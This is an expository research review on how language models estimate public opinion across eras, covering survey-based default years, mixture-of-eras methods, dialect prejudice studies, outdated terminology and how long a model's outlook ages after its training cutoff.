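The models' estimates were more permissive than the survey answers on the two questions closest to moral verdicts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models' average for whether homosexuality is justifiable was 4.3, compared with 3.6 among respondents. For abortion, the models averaged 4.1 and respondents 3.2. The respondents' averages pool surveys going back to about 1999, so real change since then could explain part of the gap. But the gap doesn't suggest that the models attribute outdated moral views to people on these subjects.

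A tilt towards self-expression may also reflect place more than time. When the prompt named no country, the models described a population most like that of countries such as Argentina, Uruguay, Taiwan and the United States. If this default still influences their answers when the prompt names Egypt, they will describe Egyptians as more liberal than they are. The models would then seem to be ahead of moral change in Egypt, when they were only mixing in opinion from other countries.

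### Whether the models know when opinion changed

When Daryani and colleagues named the year of a country's latest survey, the average distance from that survey barely changed, by less than 0.01 units for every model. Uncertainty about which year to describe is therefore unlikely to be the only reason a model's undated answers are old. The models may lack newer information, or they may have it and not use it when given only a date.

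The prompts with dates also show how much change the models estimate between surveys. For the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the median estimate covered 45% of the real distance for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58% for GPT and 68% for Qwen. The models got the general direction right more often than the distance, with the estimated and real movements less than 90 degrees apart in 83% to 92% of the 36 countries. All the models overestimated the movement in the four countries that had barely changed.

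When nearly every country moves the same way, a model could get the direction right just by predicting that every country gradually becomes more liberal. The researchers therefore compared each change in a model's estimates with the country's real change over the same years and over different years. If the estimates reflect when a country changed, the match should be closer for the same years.

Gemini did better with the right years than with the wrong ones, and so did Claude, by a narrow margin. GPT and Qwen did not, although GPT did among the 14 countries with four surveys. Only Gemini passed in every version of the test. Qwen had come closest to the real amount of movement but showed no sign of matching its timing.

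Countries that changed course are a harder test, because assuming steady progress gives the wrong answer. The six clear reversals were in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Of the 24 combinations of model and country, seven had a sharp enough turn and four met both conditions. Claude and GPT reproduced Japan's reversal, GPT reproduced Indonesia's and Gemini reproduced Jordan's. Claude's path for Zimbabwe also turned at the right survey, but covered only 19% of the real distance.

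These results make any single default year harder to interpret. A model that underestimates how much opinion changed will give similar answers for 2000 and 2018, and both may resemble a survey from between those years. The nearest survey would then reflect that underestimate as much as the age of the model's training text. The models were probably also trained on published reports of the surveys, so a default year could partly depend on which wave people discussed most online.

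### Estimates of opinion and the model's own verdicts

Both studies asked models to estimate other people's answers, so a lag in those estimates reflects what a model has learned about Japanese or American opinion. It does not measure the model's own views on abortion or working wives.

This distinction affects users. Someone who asks a model to help design a survey in Thailand could get an outdated picture of Thai opinion. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to put a career before marriage gets the model's own judgment, which may reflect the values of a different period.

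Applying the same method to verdicts would not solve the problem. Suppose a model always answers "agree" to the invented question about married women. Its distance from the 2000, 2010 and 2020 surveys is 0.30, 0.23 and 0.22, so its default year is 2020. But the model could have learned that answer from a feminist essay from 1920. A model that always gives the same verdict will usually be closest to the survey with the largest majority on that side, however old the text it learned from.

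A model's verdict can be more useful for dating its values when majority opinion has reversed. Most Americans disapproved of working wives in 1936 and most approved by 1969, so a model that disapproves disagrees with the majority in every survey in that series from 1969 on. Approval matches the majority in all of those surveys, so we can't use it to tell whether the model's outlook fits 1969 or 2025.

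## Telling one era's values from a mixture of eras

The method always produces a default year, even for a model whose values combine several periods, so that year can be misleading. Suppose public approval of some practice was 20% in 1980, 45% in 2000 and 70% in 2020, and a model estimates 45%. That matches the 2000 survey exactly, but a model that gave equal weight to 1980 and 2020 would also estimate 45%, even if it had learned nothing about 2000.

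The difference would show in the model's answers to other questions. A model with the values of the public in 2000 should resemble that public on most subjects, while a model that mixes values from different eras can give combinations of answers that no public ever gave.

### The mixture as a weighted sum

If a model mixes the three surveys, its estimate is:

estimate = w₁ × (share in 1980) + w₂ × (share in 2000) + w₃ × (share in 2020)

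The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. For a question with several answer options, the formula applies to each option.

In the example, 0.20w₁ + 0.45w₂ + 0.70w₃ has to equal 0.45. This holds whenever w₁ and w₃ are equal, so the weight could be all on 2000, split evenly between 1980 and 2020, or split evenly among all three years. Asking the model the same question a thousand more times would not narrow down the possible weights, and neither would asking a second question on which approval rose steadily, say from 10% to 30% to 50%.

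Questions with different histories are more useful, as these invented figures show.

| Approval | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 | Estimate from the outlook of 2000 | Estimate from an equal mixture of 1980 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 20% | 45% | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| Early rise | 20% | 65% | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| Rise and fall | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

If the model estimates 45% on the steady question and 36% on the one that rose and fell, the only weights that fit both are 0.2 on 2000 and 0.4 on each of the other years.

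Ecologists have the same problem when they work out an animal's diet from the isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of an element) in its tissues. *Estimating the Diets of Animals Using Stable Isotopes* (Hopkins and Ferguson, 2012) describes a standard calculation that can find the shares of at most n + 1 foods from n isotope measurements. By the same rule, n yes-or-no questions can give the weights of at most n + 1 survey years, so separating all seven completed waves of the World Values Survey would take at least six questions.

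Even that many may not be enough. *Diagnosing underdetermination in stable isotope mixing models* (Osada, Matsubayashi and Tayasu, 2021) reports that the shares stay uncertain when three or more foods lie on one line, and that measuring more elements helps but collecting more samples does not. In its simulation of four foods and two isotopes, the usual method estimated one food's share at 24%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 49%. The general condition for identifying the shares is linear independence, which *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) credits to Yakowitz and Spragins. For surveys, this means that no year's results can be a weighted sum of the other years' results.

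Public opinion may often fail to meet this condition. Suppose nobody changes their mind, and opinion shifts only because a younger generation replaces an older one. If half of the replacement between 1980 and 2020 had happened by 2000, the public of 2000 was an equal mixture of the publics of 1980 and 2020 on every question. The two explanations would then be impossible to tell apart, however many questions were asked. The most useful questions are those on which people changed their minds, especially if opinion later turned back.

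Small errors in the model's estimate can also have large effects. If approval went from 20% to 50% to 70%, the outlook of 2000 and the equal mixture differ by only 5 points, so a 2-point error changes the weight on 2000 by 0.4. On the question that rose and fell, the same error changes the weight by 0.07.

The formula also assumes the same weights for every question, although a model can learn an old attitude to one subject and a recent attitude to another. A researcher can test this assumption by fitting the weights on half the questions and using them to predict the model's estimates for the rest. No set of weights can produce some estimates, such as 80% on the steady question. A model whose estimates lean towards an even split can also look like a mixture of eras, so the researcher should include an even split as a further component.

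### What ChronoCulture found

Daryani and colleagues combined ten questions into a single position for each country. Saha and colleagues' benchmark, ChronoCulture, keeps its questions separate. It uses 408 questions that the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme asked between 1985 and 2022. Each of its 10,360 pairs matches an older and a newer result for the same question in the same country, and the pairs cover 72 countries. Opinion was stable in a quarter of the pairs, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.03 or less between the two years. In 390 pairs it moved by 0.20 or more.

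Six models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models) estimated the response distribution for both years of each pair, and once more with no year in the prompt. To avoid confusing a model's lack of knowledge about a country with a lack of knowledge about change, Saha and colleagues kept only the 75% of question-country combinations where the model's undated estimate came closest to at least one survey. This left 7,767 pairs for each model. The filter could remove some of the answers a mixture would produce, since the average of two distant years may resemble neither, but Llama's results showed the same pattern without it.

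In 80% to 87% of changed pairs, both of a model's estimates were closest to the same year's survey, and that survey was the older one almost as often as the newer one. Each estimate was closest to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of pairs.

A constant error could explain part of this result. If approval rose from 40% to 50% and a model estimated 52% and 62%, it would get the change exactly right, but both estimates would be closest to the newer survey. This is plausible because about 70% of the changed pairs moved by less than 0.10.

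The size of the estimated change is better evidence. When opinion had moved by 0.20 or more, the models gave identical estimates for both years in 10% to 33% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the estimated change was usually in the right direction, but the median was only 26% to 40% of the real change. The models also estimated a noticeable change in about a third of the pairs where opinion had been stable.

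Results varied by subject. The models got the direction of change right for 94% of the pairs about family and gender roles in the International Social Survey Programme that moved by at least 0.10. For democracy, social inequality and work, the figure was between 45% and 52%, partly because the models often gave the same estimate for both years. Democracy was among the subjects the models estimated best when opinion was stable, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain its low figure. A single score across all subjects could therefore understate how well a model follows change in opinion about working wives and overstate how well it does so for military rule.

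### Default years, question by question

When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match more often than any other single survey. But for every model, earlier surveys together made up more than half of the closest matches.

| Closest survey | Six models | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama's questions, if every year were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 46% to 48% | 46% | 41% |
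| In between | 16% to 17% | 17% | 18% |
| Oldest | 37% to 38% | 38% | 41% |

The last column combines two comparisons that Saha and colleagues made for Llama. On questions with exactly two survey years, the newest year was closest in 55% of cases, compared with 50% if years were picked at random. On questions with three or more years, it was closest in 36%, compared with 31% at random. Across both groups, random picking would have made an earlier year the closest match in about 59% of cases. Llama's 54% is slightly lower than that, so it is not evidence of an old outlook.

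Scattered default years are also weak evidence of a mixture, because a model's errors are often larger than the change in opinion. Suppose approval rose by 6 points between two surveys, and a model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the model's answers were centred on the newer survey, they would be closer to that survey than to the older one in 65% of cases. If they were centred on the older survey, that share would be 35%. If they were centred halfway between the two, the split would be even, whether the answers reflected the values of a year in the middle or an equal mixture of both years.

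The prompt's wording adds more uncertainty. Saha and colleagues tested Llama on 300 pairs using two alternative instructions, one about a nationally representative survey and one about 100 adults. These changed its estimates by 0.06 to 0.07 on average, more than opinion itself changed in many pairs. Repeating the original prompt changed them by only 0.003. A question's default year is therefore worth interpreting only if it stays the same under several wordings. A mixture of eras becomes a reasonable explanation if questions on related subjects then share a default year and questions on other subjects have a different one.

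### How the most common answer hides change

Many benchmarks count a model's answer as correct if it matches the most common human answer. This is a poor way to detect change, because 68.2% of the changed pairs in ChronoCulture have the same most common answer in both years. In 1996, 70% of Bangladeshis surveyed said army rule was a very bad way to govern their country. By 2018 only 39% did, and the share calling it very or fairly good had risen from 7% to 39%. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, so a model that always chose it would be marked correct for both years.

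The opposite error is less frequent. In 8.5% of the stable pairs, the most common answer changed although opinion barely moved. Between 1987 and 1992, for example, Americans' most common description of the conflict between unemployed people and people with jobs changed from "not very strong" to "strong", although the share giving each answer shifted by less than 5 percentage points.

### What happens when the prompt names a year

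If a model can tell one period's values from another's, naming a year in the prompt should bring its estimate closer to that year's survey. In ChronoCulture, naming the year moved the estimate closer in 20% to 44% of cases and further away in about as many. Some models' estimates often didn't change at all, and DeepSeek-V3 gave exactly the same estimate with and without the newer year in 54% of cases.

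One clear exception to the average is that naming the older year helped all six models when opinion had moved by 0.20 or more. It improved 49% to 64% of their estimates and worsened 20% to 29%, though the average gain was still small, at 0.03 to 0.05. Naming the newer year made almost no difference, which agrees with what Daryani and colleagues found for the latest survey year.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similarly weak response over a much shorter period. They asked models to answer as particular participants in a survey repeated during the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding the date or a description of events at the time changed the accuracy of three of the four models by less than one percentage point. The models usually recognised the date when asked, so a failure to register it does not explain the weak response.

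At least three explanations could account for such results.

**The model may have blended the values of different periods**, so naming a year does little to bring out that period's values. The spread of default years fits this explanation, but it also fits random error. Naming an older year does help after a large change, which is evidence against a complete blend because the model must have kept something specific to that period.

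**The model holds one recent picture and adjusts it too little.** This would explain why naming the newer year adds nothing, and why the models usually get the direction of a large change right but understate its size. It doesn't explain why, after the largest changes, the models were accurate for only the older year in 26% to 31% of pairs, compared with 33% to 41% for only the newer year. A model with a purely recent picture should rarely be right about only the older year.

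**The model knows the past, but the prompt fails to bring out that knowledge.** The best evidence for this concerns facts rather than values. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as if its knowledge ended in a certain year, then asked whether later events had ever happened, using only events it could date correctly. The model followed the instruction 72% of the time. The rate rose to almost 90% when the model first had to restate the cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact.

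Training can bring out older knowledge too. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2's answers best fitted 2019, although its training text ran to 2022. They then trained it on answers that were correct in an earlier year, using questions it could already sometimes answer and leaving dates out of the prompts. When they chose 2010, its score on other questions, judged by the correct answers for 2010, rose to as much as 2.8 times the original.

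Attitudes may be harder to recover than facts. Many web pages name a past office-holder, but few give the percentage of Jordanians who held some opinion in 2001. In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), a model filled in missing years of the American General Social Survey, but only after training on answers from other years. This shows that a model can learn the history of opinion from survey data, but not that it knew that history before the training.

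### A test to separate the explanations

A researcher could distinguish these explanations by using questions on which opinion has changed in different ways, along with stronger methods of eliciting past values. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the invented questions above. The predictions assume that the mixture gives each year a third of the weight, and that the model with a recent picture makes 40% of the necessary adjustment. In each cell, the first figure is for the steady rise and the second is for the rise and fall. The real figures for 2000 are 45% and 60%.

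| Explanation | No year in the prompt | Prompt names 2000 | Prompt names 2000, after recall or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 45%, 40% | Little change | Little change |
| One recent picture | 70%, 30% | 60%, 42% | Little change |
| Unused knowledge of the past | Could match either row above | Could match either row above | Near 45%, 60% |

The undated estimates show whether the model mixes eras or reflects recent values, and the last column shows whether it had information that its first answers left out. A model might mix eras by default and still recall the values of 2000 when prompted well.

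In the recall step, the model would restate the year and give a dated fact about the subject before estimating. Asking it to reason at length may make its estimates worse. When Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step about questions whose answers depended indirectly on later events, its success rate fell from 51% to 25%, possibly because the reasoning led it to recall those events.

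For the training step, the researcher would use survey results from 2000 on some questions, then test the model on others about different subjects and countries. The test has to include some questions on which opinion rose and some on which it fell. Otherwise the model could improve just by making every estimate a little more conservative. Training a second copy on results from randomly mixed years would show how much of the improvement comes from practice at estimating surveys.

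Researchers may find suitable questions in the six countries where Daryani and colleagues found that values had reversed direction. Llama 3.3 70B is a practical model to start with because researchers can download and train it, and because Saha and colleagues have released code that rebuilds the survey data they tested it on.

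## Testing for old stereotypes and outdated terms

Opinion survey questions name the group they are about, so they can miss attitudes that a model shows only indirectly. To find these attitudes, researchers change one detail that hints at who a person is, keep the rest of the prompt the same and compare the model's choices. To tell which era an attitude comes from, they also need a record of what people believed in different years.

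### The same message in two dialects

The best-known test of this kind is a dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues, which tested now-obsolete models from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. It adapts an experiment in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They also tested tweets in the two dialects that were not translations of each other.

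They put each tweet into prompts such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For the translated pairs, the score for an adjective is:

association = average of ln(probability after African American English ÷ probability after standard English)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the African American English version and 0.2% after the other, that pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69, to the average. A positive average means that the model links the word more strongly with African American English.

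The adjectives come from surveys in which American students chose the five words that best described an ethnic group. Psychologists ran the surveys in 1933, 1951 and 1969, and another team repeated them in 2012. An earlier version of the dialect study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists each model's top five adjectives. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all had "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy", in slightly different orders. GPT-4 had "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

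The dialect also affected the models' decisions. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, guard and singer, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. The gap was wider for GPT-4, which convicted 49.8% and 35.3%. When defendants had committed first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of those who used African American English to death rather than life in prison, compared with 22.8% of those who used standard English, though T5 showed almost no difference.

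These decisions are evidence of prejudice, but they don't show how old that prejudice is, because the researchers had no record of how people in 1933 would have decided the same cases. Only the adjectives can be compared across decades.

### Newer models

The prejudice persists in more recent models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to judge the writer educated when the text was in African American English, by an average of 69 percentage points. They were also less likely to judge the writer hireable, by 31 points. However, when the texts differed only in a person's name, all 19 rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with White names, by an average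 of 3 points.

Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for names, where bias is easy to check, and largely haven't corrected for dialect. But these dialect results come from only 15 pairs of texts. The study also included no other informal dialect, so some of the gap could be a penalty for informal writing in general.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap usually grew when both versions appeared in one prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger in side-by-side prompts than when the versions were rated separately. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompts widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4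 model.

This seems to contradict the favourable answers that Hofmann and colleagues got when they asked about people and mentioned race, but Kondapally and colleagues asked about tweets and named a dialect. A model may have learned to describe Black people favourably without learning to rate their dialect fairly.

A third study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), found much weaker effects when it tested ten open models on housing decisions with a different list of adjectives. For a prospective tenant, African American English made "unstable" 33% more likely and "shady" 23% more likely. On average, though, dialect had only a modestly larger effect than a trivial change, such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". For a prospective roommate, African American English made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely, which does not fit a consistent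 stereotype.

None of these three studies repeated the comparison with 1933, so the evidence for that date still comes only from the older models.

### Do the adjectives point to 1933?

Hofmann and colleagues measured how well each model's ranking of the adjectives agreed with each survey. The score is higher when the words students chose most often are near the top of the model's list, and the students' first choice counts the most. A random ranking scores 0.16 on average.

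The last column of the table shows a rough calculation for an imaginary model that is hostile but has no information about any period. The model ranks ten unfavourable words first (aggressive, cruel, dirty, ignorant, lazy, loud, rude, stubborn, stupid and suspicious) and all the other words after them, with each group in random order.

| Survey | Students' top five, among the words tested | GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 | Imaginary hostile model |
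|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 1951 | musical, lazy, ignorant, religious, stupid | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1969 | musical, lazy, sensitive, ignorant, religious | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The imaginary model also fits the 1933 list best, and fits it as well as GPT-2 does. A model can therefore appear to reflect 1933 stereotypes simply because that year's list is the most hostile. The real models did favour hostile words. Their associations had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the words' favourability, while the 2012 students' choices showed no clear correlation.

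The 1933 and 1951 lists contain the same five words and differ only in order. GPT-3.5's ranking fits the 1933 list much better than the 1951 list, largely because "lazy" came first in both the model's ranking and the 1933 survey.

Comparing only the unfavourable words is one way to allow for general hostility. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 each had all three from the 1933 list ("lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid") in their top five, and neither of the two from 2012 ("loud" and "aggressive"). Five words picked at random from the ten unfavourable ones would fit this pattern only 4% of the time, which is some sign of an older stereotype. But the three models' lists are almost identical, so they hardly count as three separate pieces of evidence.

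GPT-4, the newest model in the study, had both of the 2012 words and only one from 1933. This simple count puts it closer to 2012, though that could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the year-by-year comparison because OpenAI gave access to the probabilities of only five words at a time.

Hofmann and colleagues checked whether the models were reacting to unusual English in general. Random errors in standard English produced about half as strong a match with the 1933 stereotypes as African American English did (0.048 against 0.097), even though random errors aren't tied to any group or period. Indian English and the invented error "he am going" produced almost no match. A general bias against non-standard text therefore explains only part of the match with African American English.

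The stereotype could also come from recent prejudice that resembles the prejudice of 1933. *Stereotyping across intersections of race and age* reports that 45% of White respondents to the General Social Survey rated Black adults as lazy in 1990, and 32% did in 2010. In *Same view, different lens*, published 90 years after the first student survey, "stupid" and "lazy" were again among the most common stereotypes of Black men. The models probably learned their associations with spellings such as "finna" (about to) from the web, where such spellings are much more common than in 1930s print. Hofmann and colleagues mention online parodies of the dialect as one possible source.

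Students in 2012 may also have been more careful about what they admitted than students in 1933, and researchers dispute how much the stereotypes really faded. If the later students hid some of their prejudice, a model that learned it from anonymous posts of the same period would wrongly appear to hold stereotypes from decades earlier.

The choice of adjectives is another problem. The surveys offered 84, but Hofmann and colleagues could use only the 37 that every model processed as a single token, which excluded "superstitious", the word students chose most often in 1933. The list also lacked newer insults such as "shady". The word "lazy" isn't specific to African Americans. Abdullah and Orji found that Nigerian Pidgin made the word 67% more likely to be applied to a prospective tenant, although the American surveys never asked about speakers of Pidgin.

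The evidence that models have hidden prejudices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those prejudices date from the 1930s. A better test would compare equally unfavourable words that were typical of different decades. Researchers could also run the test on a model trained only on recent web pages, such as Talkie's modern twin. If that model also preferred the 1933 words, researchers would not need old books to explain the result.

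### Terms that people have replaced

Outdated words are easier to date than attitudes, because style guides and glossaries record which terms people have replaced. Museums and archives use such glossaries to find words in their collections that may need an explanation. In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink tested whether models could help find these words, using 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers published between 1890 and 1941. Each excerpt had one highlighted word, such as an ethnic name or a term for a disability. Experts and crowdworkers had judged whether the word was contentious in that context by present-day standards, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were given the same task.

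With the prompt the researchers considered most balanced, GPT-4o matched the majority of people on 84% of excerpts and Llama on 79%. The models agreed with people about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Most of the models' errors were false alarms. People flagged the word in about a quarter of the excerpts, GPT-4o in 30% and Llama in 37%.

| Dutch term | Excerpts | Flagged by most people | Flagged by the two models |
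|---|---|---|---|
| eskimo | 24 | 67% | 100% and 100% |
| inuit | 9 | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| indiaan (Indian) | 20 | 60% | 75% and 100% |
| misvormden (the deformed) | 16 | 56% | 81% and 88% |
| handicap | 12 | 8% | 25% and 42% |
| dwerggroei (dwarfism) | 41 | 2% | 37% and 83% |
| homo | 10 | 20% | 0% and 0% |

For ethnic names, the models clearly distinguished the old term "eskimo" from its replacement, "inuit". They were less reliable on disability, where they often flagged words that people considered acceptable. Some of these words may not have referred to people, since "handicap" can mean a horse race and "dwarf" can describe a plant's growth. Zhao and colleagues found similar mistakes elsewhere, such as a model flagging "primitive" when it described the condition of a plantation.

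The models may have done better than their scores suggest on some words whose meaning has changed. In some excerpts "homo" meant "human", and "marron", which can refer to people who escaped slavery, meant "brown". People flagged such uses as contentious more often than the models did, possibly because they didn't know the older meaning. The study counts these cases as contentious terms that the models missed, although the models may have understood the old text better than the people did.

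Llama flagged 57% of the excerpts when given the full guidelines in Dutch, but only 17% when given a short Dutch question. A single flagging rate is therefore a poor measure of how sensitive a model is to old terms.

On this evidence, the two models' standards for words are not old-fashioned and are, if anything, stricter than those of the people who judged the excerpts. The models may be following newer norms, or they may be generally cautious about any word that often appears in discussions of offensive language.

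### Using a term, quoting it and sharing the attitude

Recognising an outdated term is different from avoiding it, and neither shows a model's attitude. Suppose a model is transcribing a 1910 notice about a "home for the deformed". It should keep the word "deformed", because changing it would falsify the record. If it uses the same word in its own description of a present-day care home, its vocabulary is out of date. A model that writes "disabled people" throughout may still have an outdated attitude if it recommends only low-paid work for them.

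A fuller test would separately measure how often a model uses outdated terms, corrects them in modern text, and wrongly removes them from historical documents. The researcher could ask the model to describe a person's condition without giving it a term to use, to edit a modern leaflet that contains an outdated term, and to transcribe a historical document that contains one. To test the model's attitude towards disabled people, the researcher would give it two job applications that differ only in whether they mention a disability, and compare its recommendations.

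People who used a term in the past did not all have the same attitude either. A newspaper writer in 1910 could admire the people they called "eskimo", which was then the ordinary name. Writers today can also use "inuit" with contempt.

### What word filters remove

Filters that delete every page containing a listed word, like the one used for the web corpus C4, can also remove what members of a group wrote about themselves. For example, one tweet in the dialect study uses a form of a racial slur to mean "a guy". A word filter would delete this tweet but keep its standard English translation, which has "a guy" in place of the slur.

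*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters remove a disproportionate amount of text in African American English. The dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. A model trained on so little text by its speakers may learn about them mainly from what other people write, including parodies.

This can happen even when the filter treats every page alike. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages by members of a group and 9,000 pages about the group by outsiders. Half of the members' pages use an old name that the group has reclaimed, but only a tenth of the outsiders' pages do. Deleting every page with that name leaves 500 pages by members and 8,100 by outsiders, so the members' share falls from 10% to about 6%. If the outsiders' remaining pages are politely worded but prejudiced, the filter has made the training data about the group worse.

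Developers also have to decide which terms count as outdated, and the people concerned often disagree. Many disabled people in Britain prefer "disabled people", while others, particularly in the United States, prefer "people with disabilities". "Inuit" can't always replace "Eskimo", because the Yupik of Alaska are not Inuit. Researchers who study the same dialect call it African American English, African American Vernacular English or African American Language.

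The people who judged the Dutch excerpts agreed unanimously on only 60% of them. But when Zhao and colleagues gave a model the same excerpt several times, it nearly always gave the same answer, even where people were divided. An archive that relied on one model's answers would therefore not learn which terms are still in dispute.

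## Measuring what a model misses after its training text ends

After a developer stops collecting text for a model, a word can fall out of favour or public opinion can change. The model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so its outlook gets older until the developer replaces the model.

### How old an outlook is

The age of a model's outlook has three parts:

age of outlook = writing delay + release gap + time since release

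The writing delay is how long a new norm takes to become common in the kind of text that models learn from. The release gap is the time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release.

Developers publish the dates for everything except the writing delay. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2025 and a release date of 24 November 2025, and its *Model deprecations* page gives a retirement date of 22 January 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page gives a cutoff of 30 September 2024, and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a release date of 7 August 2025. OpenAI plans to shut the model down on 11 December 2026.

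The table also includes an older model, GPT-4o, with the cutoff and release date that TechTarget reports, and a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its *Models overview* lists the cutoff as June. The retirement dates are for the API, which developers use to build a model into their own products.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Retirement | Release gap | Time in service | Cutoff to retirement |
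|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | January 2027 | 6 months | 32 months | 38 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 10 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 6 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 or later | 3 months | 12 months or more | 15 months or more |

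The result depends on which cutoff a researcher uses. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two cutoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, six months apart. The GPT-4o row is also based on the assumption that the versions still in the API, from August and November 2024, have the same cutoff as the original.

How long a model stays in service also depends on the product. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, eleven months before its API shutdown. The company had withdrawn the model once before, then restored it after some subscribers said they preferred it and asked for more time. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. Models that anyone can download have no retirement date, so someone could still be running Llama 3.3 70B in 2035.

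The writing delay is harder to estimate. Suppose writers produce 1,000 passages a year approving of some practice for ten years, and then every new passage condemns it. At the same rate of writing, the condemning passages take ten years to reach half of the total. If the dispute makes people write 4,000 passages a year, that takes two and a half years. A norm that changes quietly may therefore take much longer to reach a model than one that changes after a public dispute. Effective cutoffs three to five years before the stated ones also suggest a long delay, but they are based on copies of Wikipedia pages rather than on norms.

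If the writing delay is two years, which is only a guess, GPT-5's outlook was almost three years old at release and will be just over four years old at shutdown. Post-training may update parts of it, since developers can collect ratings and example answers after the cutoff.

### What the age means for same-sex marriage

Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid. Support rose from 40% in May 2009 to 63% in May 2019, an average of 2.3 points a year. It reached 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in 2026. A researcher can estimate how far an old outlook would be from current opinion by multiplying the yearly change by the outlook's age.

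| Period | Support | Change per year | Error of a two-year-old outlook | Error of a four-year-old outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2019 | 40% to 63% | +2.3 points | 4.6 points too low | 9.2 points too low |
| 2021 to 2024 | 70% to 69% | −0.3 points | 0.7 points too high | 1.3 points too high |
| 2022 to 2026 | 71% to 65% | −1.5 points | 3.0 points too high | 6.0 points too high |

The two-year errors are too small for a pair of polls to detect reliably. Gallup's 2026 poll has a margin of error of 4 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly 6. Even in the fast decade, opinion took about two and a half years to move that far.

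Question order can affect a poll result as much as the year does. Support was 33% in March 2004 and 42% in May 2004, when pollsters asked about gay rights and relations beforehand. That nine-point difference equals about four years of change in the fast decade. A researcher who compares a model with the Gallup series should therefore match the question order as well as the wording.

Multiplying by age works only when opinion changes steadily. Gallup also asks whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, and the share who said yes fell from 71% in May 2022 to 64% a year later. A model with the outlook of May 2022 would have been 7 points too high by May 2023, an error equal to three years of the earlier rise in support for same-sex marriage. It would still have been 7 points too high in 2025, because acceptance had stayed at 64%. After a sudden shift, the error depends mainly on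 whether the model's outlook dates from before or after the shift. Gallup asks only about 750 people this question, so the fall could be partly chance, but the three later polls of 64%, 64% and 62% make a real decline more likely.

A short lag can also put a model's verdict on the minority side when opinion is almost evenly split. Americans' support for same-sex marriage was 44% in May 2010 and 53% in May 2013. A verdict that matched the majority view in 2010 would have been against same-sex marriage in 2013, when most Americans supported it. A three-year lag in 2026 would not change the verdict, because the majority was already in favour three years earlier.

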